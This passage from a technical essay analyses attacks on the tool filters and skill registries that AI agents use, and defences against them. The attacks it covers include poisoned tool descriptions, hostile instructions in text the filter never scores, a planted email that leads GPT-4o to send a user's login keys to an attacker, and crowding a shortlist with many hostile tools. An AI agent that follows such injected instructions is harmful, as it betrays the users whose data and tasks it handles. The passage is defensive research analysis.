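The ClawHub study's transfer result is weaker than it looks. Passages fitted to an open model raised the skill's score with OpenAI's model in 79% to 80% of cases, but by too little to change the ranking much. The modified skills reached the top ten in 50% to 62% of cases, while an average skill competing against 20 others would get there about half the time anyway. Skills with passages fitted directly to OpenAI's model reached the top ten in 80% of cases.

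Combining embeddings with other scoring methods lets fewer hostile documents through. In *SilentRetrieval*, hostile documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions when the search used embeddings alone. This fell to 79.2% with keyword search added, 73.2% with a reranker, and 67.3% with both. The reranker also took 120 milliseconds. Although the methods measure relevance differently, hostile text that is relevant tends to score well on all of them.

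### Text that the filter did not score

Some filters, including Tool Attention and WSO2's API Manager, score a short text and then give the model a longer one. Agent skills work in much the same way. The agent first sees a name and short description, and loads the rest of the file when it needs it. An attacker can therefore put hostile, off-topic instructions in the unscored part without lowering the similarity score.

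The direct remedy is to score exactly the text that the model will receive. This makes the attack difficult again, but Chang's results suggest that an attacker can still succeed, and longer texts can make legitimate tools harder to match. Alternatively, the software can insert only the text it scored, plus the names and types of the parameters, but the model then loses any detailed guidance on using the tool.

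A description that changes after indexing creates a similar gap, because the filter may still be using the old embedding when the host fetches the new text. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), hosts retrieve the latest tool names and descriptions when they restart or when their configuration file changes. The agent can therefore receive a different description from the one the filter scored. An operator can close this gap by storing a fingerprint of each description beside its embedding. If the current text does not match the fingerprint, the software withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the new text and the filter has scored it.

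### Requests that contain an outsider's words

The argument so far applies when the user writes the request. If the filter instead scores tools against a web page or an email, an attacker who wrote that text and has a tool in the catalogue controls both texts being compared. Since identical texts have a cosine similarity of 1, the attacker can make the score as high as necessary.

Scoring tools against only the user's words removes this condition for a filter that runs before the model. If the agent writes its own searches, the operator can instead fix the set of searchable tools before the agent opens any outside data.

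A similarity search can also bring hostile data into the context, and a filter on tools does not examine that search. Chang and colleagues added one hostile email to a mailbox that held many genuine emails on the same subject. When the user asked for a summary of a common topic, the search found the hostile email, and GPT-4o sent the user's private login keys to the attacker in more than 80% of trials.

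### Scanning descriptions

A scanner checks each tool's description for signs of an attack before the agent can use the tool. Scanners work well against obvious attacks. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three scanners made for MCP caught every description that marked its hidden instructions with a prominent tag.

The same three programs did much worse on less obvious text, flagging at most 2.1% of ToolHijacker's descriptions. A detector built on a language model flagged 85.3% of those, because they contained explicit instructions to choose the tool, but it flagged none of TSA's, and no detector in the study flagged more than 4.25% of TSA's. People also had trouble spotting TSA's descriptions. When they ranked six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least (6), the honest one averaged 4.03 and TSA's averaged 4.00.

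Shi, Yuan and colleagues had already found that three general-purpose detectors missed most of ToolHijacker's descriptions, although the test used only seven descriptions for each catalogue. The best detector, which looks for passages to which a language model assigns low probability, caught three of the seven. Saha, Faghih and Feizi built a scanning process like the one used by the ClawHub registry and found that malicious skills escaped a blocking verdict in 36.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how the attacker had disguised them.

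A scanner that checks descriptions also finds nothing wrong when the description is accurate and the harm is in the code. For example, the hostile refund tool could have an accurate description, refund the customer as requested and also send the card details to the tool's owner. *MalTool* (2026) notes that research on malicious tools has focused on descriptions and paid little attention to code.

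### Generating descriptions from the code

TRUSTDESC, a system by Ye and colleagues, targets the second premise by not letting the publisher write the description. It first finds the code that a tool can run and discards the rest. It then removes the programmers' comments, shortens long names and deletes words of praise from them, and has a language model describe what remains. Finally, an agent tests the claims in the new description, and the system deletes any that fail.

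On 208 tasks with 52 tools, the agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the publishers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones. Generating each description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

The security test used seven published attacks, five with hidden instructions and two with misleading claims. None of the hostile wording appeared in the generated descriptions. This result comes from reading the descriptions, without running an agent against the attacks, and the sample is small.

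Another test used an attacker who adapts to the system by choosing flattering names for functions and variables in the code. Each altered tool competed with its original, so an unbiased agent would choose the altered one half the time. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tools between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. The test used 12 tools with four tasks each, so the highest figure may be due to chance. If it is not, an attacker could keep the names from the best round.

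TRUSTDESC leaves two large gaps, both of which Ye and colleagues place outside its scope. It assumes that the code does nothing malicious when it runs, and it needs access to the code. They had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first sampled because those servers were remote or required a paid account. The operator of a remote server can also show one version of the code and run another.

An accurate description doesn't guarantee a safe tool either. When the researchers removed the security checks from a tool and generated a new description, the agent still chose that version over the original 41.6% of the time. If a hostile tool does issue refunds, its generated description will include that function, and the tool will match refund requests as well as it did with its original description.

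### Planning with tools isolated from one another

Some hostile tools do harm by changing how the agent uses other tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence against this. Before the agent runs a call, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether its details, such as a recipient or account number, come from the user or from earlier results. The model does not see the tool descriptions during these checks, so a poisoned description cannot influence it directly.

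If a call fails either check, the software moves the tool involved into a separate group. The agent then plans its next step twice, once with each group of descriptions, and the software picks one of the two proposed steps. A poisoned weather tool in one group can no longer influence how the agent uses an email tool in the other, but the agent can still use both.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.3% to zero. Two methods that repeatedly rewrite the hostile text to get past the defence succeeded 15.5% and 13.4% of the time without Tool-Guard, and 2.1% and 0% of the time with it. With GPT-4o, the defended rate averaged 1.5% over five runs. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

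The defence combines checks with isolated planning. With GPT-4o, the checks alone kept the attack success rate at 2.1%, the same as the full system, but the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks. Adding isolated planning raised that to 72.2%. The full system used about 45% more tokens on ordinary tasks than an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long.

Shi, Wang and colleagues also tested a filter that removes tools unrelated to the task. Attacks that put hostile text in tool descriptions still succeeded at a relatively high rate, although a similar filter had worked well on AgentDojo when the hostile text was in the data that tools return.

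Tool-Guard does not address a hostile tool that the user's task seems to need. A call to instant_refund fits the request to refund order 4417, and the order number comes from the user, so the call should pass both checks. Isolated planning cannot affect what the tool then does on its own server.

### Pinning approved versions

Pinning ties an approval to the exact version of the tool definition that someone reviewed, so the approval does not cover later rewrites. Shen and colleagues note that current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes, which makes an automatic check more valuable.

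Pinning tools requires upkeep. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive releases and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. An operator who had pinned every tool would have had to review or replace more than half of them. Pinning also can't keep an old version of a remote server running. In the same study, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

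*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked a public registry for 89 days, recommends tying each approval to the exact text and regularly re-checking the whole registry. It reports that checking only the tools that changed most often in the past saves effort but misses too many changes.

A fingerprint of a tool's description detects changes only to the description. Shen and colleagues list several changes it would miss, such as new code behind the same interface, a malicious update to a software library the tool depends on, and a redirect to an attacker's server. Pinning the code as well covers the first two for tools that run on the operator's own machines. Neither measure helps if the tool was already hostile when someone approved it.

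Jamshidi and colleagues combined three defences: fingerprints, a language model that vets tool descriptions, and checks on each call. In tests with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5, unsafe tool calls fell from as many as 36% of trials to 15%. That is still a substantial share, although the tests used artificial descriptions.

### Vetting publishers

Vetting the publisher shows who wrote a tool's description and who runs its code, which a similarity score does not. An operator might accept only tools from the company whose service they connect to, or only tools from suppliers under contract. The operator has to confirm the publisher's identity using a source other than the tool's description, because a hostile publisher can claim any name there.

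Popularity is a poor safeguard against hostile tools. ClawHub's ranking adds a bonus for downloads to the scores for matching words and meaning. Saha, Faghih and Feizi imitated this ranking and gave their modified skills an average number of downloads. The skills still beat the baseline in 74% of cases.

Their result also shows a problem with adding a trust bonus to the similarity score. If approval adds 0.03 in the refund example, refund_payment rises to 0.65 and still ranks below instant_refund. If approval adds 0.10 to every honest tool's score, refund_payment ranks first, but instant_refund comes second and stays on a three-tool shortlist, so the model still reads its description.

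Approval works better as a condition that a tool must meet before its score counts, like the preconditions in Tool Attention. If A is the set of tools whose publisher and exact version the operator has approved, the shortlist becomes:

L = the k highest-scoring tools in { t : t ∈ A and s(t) ≥ θ }

In the refund example, instant_refund is not in A, so its score of 0.66 has no effect and send_email returns to third place. Similarity can only pick out relevant tools, and the filter then applies it to a set that someone has judged on other grounds.

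The judgement can still be wrong or out of date. A thief can take over an honest publisher's account, a publisher can sell a popular tool to a new owner, and a respected company can release a careless update. The attack that Liu and colleagues found most effective changed the descriptions of tools users already trusted. Pinning catches such a change if it is in the description or on the operator's side of the connection. If a remote tool's code changes but its description stays the same, the operator depends on the publisher and can limit the damage only by restricting what data the tool receives.

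## Crowding legitimate tools out of the list

If one hostile tool reaches the shortlist, the agent can still choose a legitimate one. But a top-k filter keeps only k tools, so an attacker who adds k hostile tools that all score above every legitimate tool leaves the agent with only hostile tools to choose from.

Top-k domination, a measure that Jawad and Brunel introduced in *ToolFlood*, is the share of requests for which this happens:

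top-k domination = (requests for which all k places go to hostile tools) / (all requests)

An attacker dominates a request only if their kth-best tool outscores the best honest one. The agent can lose a needed tool well before that, as in the earlier example, where a single hostile tool displaced the shop assistant's send_email.

### The three cutting rules under attack

Suppose an attacker adds five hostile refund tools to the shop assistant's catalogue, and they score between 0.64 and 0.70 (invented figures). The best legitimate tool, refund_payment, still scores 0.62, which is above the filter's threshold of 0.30. But the filter has only five places, so the hostile tools fill the list and refund_payment is left out.

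| Rule | Hostile tools admitted | Honest tools admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k (k = 5) | 5 | none |
| Threshold (θ = 0.30) | 5 | refund_payment, refund_policy, send_email, get_order |
| Both | 5 | none |

A similarity threshold alone keeps the four useful tools in the list, however many hostile tools the attacker adds. But the hostile tools also pass the threshold, and the model reads all their descriptions. At 400 tokens per tool, five hostile tools increase the list from 1,600 tokens to 3,600. With 100 hostile tools it would reach 41,600, more than the full list of 100 tools in the earlier cost example. If the list exceeded the model's context window, the software would have to shorten it and could drop useful tools, as it can with a fixed-length list.

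Applying both rules limits the tokens but brings back the crowding. Raising the threshold would remove the legitimate tools first, as it would with a single malicious tool.

### Why later checks come too late

A scanner or a careful model might reject all five hostile tools. This would prevent the harm, but the agent would have no tools left for the task.

Checks that compare search results with each other can fail completely when most of the results are hostile. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check for documents. It measures how each retrieved document shifts a language model's internal state, then discards documents that differ from the majority. The paper's proof that the remaining documents are safe assumes that fewer than half of the results are hostile, which means at most two on a list of five.

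The software has to search the catalogue again to recover the legitimate tools. An agent that runs its own searches might repeat a query to get matches that earlier searches did not return, but it would first have to detect that something was wrong with the tools it had found.

### How many hostile tools it takes

Jawad and Brunel tested the attack on a ToolBench catalogue of 11,759 legitimate tools. They chose ten tasks, such as checking email addresses, finding films and monitoring air quality. Each task had 150 differently worded requests, 100 for building the attack and 50 for testing it. The filter retrieved five tools per request.

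An average of 145 hostile tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue, produced 91% domination. That average appears to be per task, so an attacker targeting all ten tasks would need many more tools. The agent chose a hostile tool for 94.6% of requests with GPT-4o, 95.0% with GPT-5-mini and 96.1% with GPT-4o-mini. Preparing the attack cost about 25 cents in model fees.

Agents rarely chose hostile tools that weren't aimed at particular requests. When the researchers added 200 such tools, the agents chose one at most 1% of the time, or at most 4.6% in a much smaller catalogue of 199 honest tools.

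The attacker in these tests could not see the catalogue or the search results, but prepared the hostile tools with the same embedding model the filter used. With a different embedding model, 30 hostile tools still reached 69% to 87% domination.

All three agents use old models. A better model still couldn't choose a legitimate tool from a list that contains only hostile ones, although it might decline to call any. In a test with 100 hostile tools, GPT-4o declined for 7.0% of requests, up from 2.0% before the attack. Jawad and Brunel count these cases as failed attacks, but the user's task still fails. The hostile tools did nothing when called, so "attack success" here means only that the agent chose one.

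The results for smaller attacks are inconsistent. *ToolFlood* reports 84% domination with 30 hostile tools in one table, but an average of only 41% in a breakdown by task that apparently uses the same settings. The task figures range from 16% for financial requests to 72% for air quality. Attack success differs less, at 93% in the table and an average of 79% in the breakdown. For attacks with about 145 tools, reported domination ranges from 82% to 91%, so the main result looks more reliable than the claim that a few dozen tools are enough.

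### Guessing the length of the list

The attacker has to decide how many hostile tools to aim at each request, and may not know how many tools the filter selects. Jawad and Brunel tested what happens when the attacker guesses that number wrong, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Length the attacker assumed | Hostile tools added | Domination, 5 places | Attack success, 5 places | Domination, 10 places | Attack success, 10 places |
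|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 18% | 70% | 0% | 62% |
| 2 | 59 | 50% | 82% | 12% | 66% |
| 5 | 145 | 82% | 92% | 52% | 80% |
| 10 | 311 | 90% | 93% | 82% | 90% |

If the attacker guesses too low and prepares for five places when the filter has ten, domination falls from 82% to 52%. The agent still chooses a hostile tool for 80% of requests, because hostile tools outnumber or outrank the legitimate ones on many of the mixed lists.

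An attacker who overestimates the length of the list only creates more tools than necessary. Keeping the length secret or varying it therefore gives little protection. For example, Anthropic's tool search lets the model set its own limit on the number of results. If an embedding search had that option, an attacker could create enough tools to fill a long list.

### Six defences

Jawad and Brunel then tested six defences against 100 hostile tools, with five places on the list and GPT-4o as the agent.

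| Defence | Domination | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Scanner for injected instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Hybrid scoring | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Diversity re-ranking | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Publisher reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 0% | 41.4% |

The scanner, Meta's Prompt Guard, made no difference because the hostile descriptions contain no instructions and only describe tools that seem to fit the request. Hybrid scoring barely helped, probably because descriptions aimed at particular requests tend to share the requests' wording as well as their meaning.

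#### Removing near-duplicates

This defence removes a tool if its similarity to a higher-ranked one exceeds 0.92. Most of the attacker's tools stayed because they resembled the requests without being copies of each other. If the software left the removed tools' places empty, part of the fall in domination may come from shorter lists rather than from the return of honest tools.

A stricter limit would catch more of the hostile tools and might remove few tools from real catalogues. In Afsar's sample of MCP tools, only 2.8% were near-duplicates even at a similarity of 0.70, although that figure would differ with another embedding model. Each was on the same server as its near-duplicate, and an agent may need both, for example one to message a person and another to message a channel. The filter also keeps whichever of two similar tools ranks higher, so if a hostile refund tool outranks a legitimate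 one, the filter removes the legitimate one.

#### Diversity re-ranking

Diversity re-ranking fills the list one place at a time and penalises tools that resemble those already chosen. The version in the test, maximal marginal relevance, works through the 50 highest-scoring tools. At each step it picks the tool with the highest value:

value(t) = λ × s(t) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between t and any tool already chosen)

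The test used λ = 0.5. The first place has no penalty, so it goes to the tool with the highest similarity to the request, which is hostile in the refund example. Suppose refund_payment has a similarity of 0.80 to that hostile tool and get_order has 0.30. Their values are then:

refund_payment: 0.5 × 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.80 = −0.09

get_order: 0.5 × 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.035

The method returns get_order before refund_payment. A legitimate refund tool resembles a malicious one, so the tool the user needs most receives the largest penalty.

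An example from *ToolFlood* helps explain why domination fell by more than half after re-ranking while attack success fell only to 74.6%. A user asks for a schedule for learning a language. Before re-ranking, all five tools on the list were hostile. Afterwards, the list included one honest tool, but a hostile tool was still first. In another example, re-ranking removed the only hostile tool but also dropped two honest ones that resembled the top result.

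#### Publisher reputation

The reputation defence ranks tools by a weighted score:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × reputation

Legitimate tools had a reputation of 1 and hostile tools 0.3. A legitimate tool starts 0.21 points ahead, so a hostile tool ranks above it only if its similarity is more than 0.30 higher. In the refund example, the best hostile tool's similarity is 0.08 higher than refund_payment's, so refund_payment would rank first.

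The 56.2% domination is surprisingly high given that head start. The closest legitimate tool had an average similarity of about 0.53, so a hostile tool would typically have needed a similarity above 0.83 to outrank it. One possible explanation is that the software re-scored only the leading candidates, and hostile tools had already filled that group.

The test also assumed that the reputations were correct. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a public reputation system for AI agents on three blockchains. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on the most expensive blockchain and less than half a cent on the other two. The study flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake accounts.

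Download counts are also a weak signal for new tools. Saha, Faghih and Feizi gave their modified skills no downloads and compared them with newly published skills under a ranking like ClawHub's. The modified skills outranked the new ones 94% of the time at launch and 40% of the time after an hour, probably because the genuine skills had gained downloads by then.

#### A limit per publisher

The most effective defence allowed each publisher at most two of the five places in the list. Jawad and Brunel published all the hostile tools from a single account, so those tools could fill only two places. The attack still succeeded 41.4% of the time, close to the 40% expected if an agent chose at random from five tools, two of them hostile. A cap of one place per publisher might roughly halve that rate, but nobody has tested this.

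Google similarly limits web search results, generally showing no more than two top results from the same site. It usually counts a subdomain as part of the main site, and makes exceptions when more results from one site seem especially relevant. A tool filter could not safely copy that exception, because attackers write hostile tools to look especially relevant.

A cap can also remove tools that a task needs, because tasks often need several tools from one service. If the shop's payment company publishes refund_payment, send_email and get_order, a cap of two cuts one of them. The defence test did not measure how any of the six methods affects ordinary requests. The operator could exempt publishers it has vetted, but an attacker who took over an exempt account could then fill the list.

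### Cheap identities

An attacker can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. If each account can fill at most c places, filling a list of k places requires k / c accounts, rounded up. For example, a list of five places with a cap of two requires three accounts.

Accounts are easy to get in an open catalogue. To publish in the official MCP Registry, a developer needs only a GitHub login or proof of owning a web domain. The registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove spam, including servers created in bulk, but keep servers that do the same thing as others. They could find it hard to identify hostile tools as spam if each one seems to do a real job. They are considering stricter limits on how fast people can publish.

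*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a copy of the ClawHub registry. It found that attackers often upload many skills at a time and republish the same skill under new authors. A cap would limit the bulk uploads but not the republishing.

In a Sybil attack, an attacker uses many false identities. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks, showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A publisher cap therefore needs someone to make identities hard or expensive to fake, for example by checking company records or requiring a deposit.

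Reputation scores do not avoid this requirement. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation formula can resist false identities if it treats all participants alike. Some formulas can resist them by treating participants differently, for example by giving more weight to people the operator already trusts. Payment records alone aren't enough either. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for markets where agents buy services, points out that an attacker can raise its rank by moving money between accounts it controls, paying only the fees.

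Any such measure also disadvantages honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick, whose work the same publishing study summarises, found that when people can easily replace their identities, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones.

An operator could accept that drawback and count all unapproved publishers as one under the cap. Opening more accounts would then not help the attacker, and at least three of the five places would go to approved tools or stay empty. Honest newcomers would have to compete with the attacker for the other two. None of these studies tested this rule. It would prevent an attacker from dominating the list, but attack success might remain near 41%, since two hostile tools could still reach it. Scoring only approved tools, as in the refund example, keeps all unapproved tools off the list.

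### Monitoring for unusual tools

An operator might also look for tools that appear on far more lists than they should. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes this method for documents. According to the paper, a normal document is expected to appear in the results for 2% to 5% of searches, while one designed to match everything may appear in 20% to 50% or more.

The method would probably miss many of the tools in a large crowding attack. If 145 hostile tools fill all five places for every request about one task, each appears on an average of 5/145, or 3.4%, of those lists, and on a smaller share of the lists for all requests. Some tools will appear more often than average, and an attack with only 30 tools would be easier to spot because each would appear on about 17% of the task's lists. Counting appearances by publisher would reveal an attacker who uses a single account, but this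 again works only if extra accounts are hard to create.

### Other requests and vetted catalogues

The attack does not depend on the exact wording of requests. Jawad and Brunel reworded the test requests in six ways, such as lengthening them or making them more formal, and attack success stayed within two percentage points of the original. The largest drop in domination was 11.4 points, when they shortened the requests to eight words. All the requests belonged to the ten tasks the attacker had prepared for, so the tests do not show how often the hostile tools would appear for other kinds of request, or how well the attack would work on the mixed traffic of a real service.

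The results also apply only to open catalogues, where a stranger can add a hundred tools. Jawad and Brunel did not test a catalogue in which a company checks publishers and reviews each submission. They argue that these catalogues are harder to attack but not immune, since verifying a publisher's identity does not limit what the publisher can write in its tool descriptions.

Attackers can also take over a verified publisher. In September 2025, a self-spreading program used stolen passwords and keys to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the TanStack project's release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. Both attacks altered existing packages rather than flooding search results. To fill a tool list in a catalogue with a publisher cap, an attacker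 would need to take over several accounts, or one exempt from the cap.
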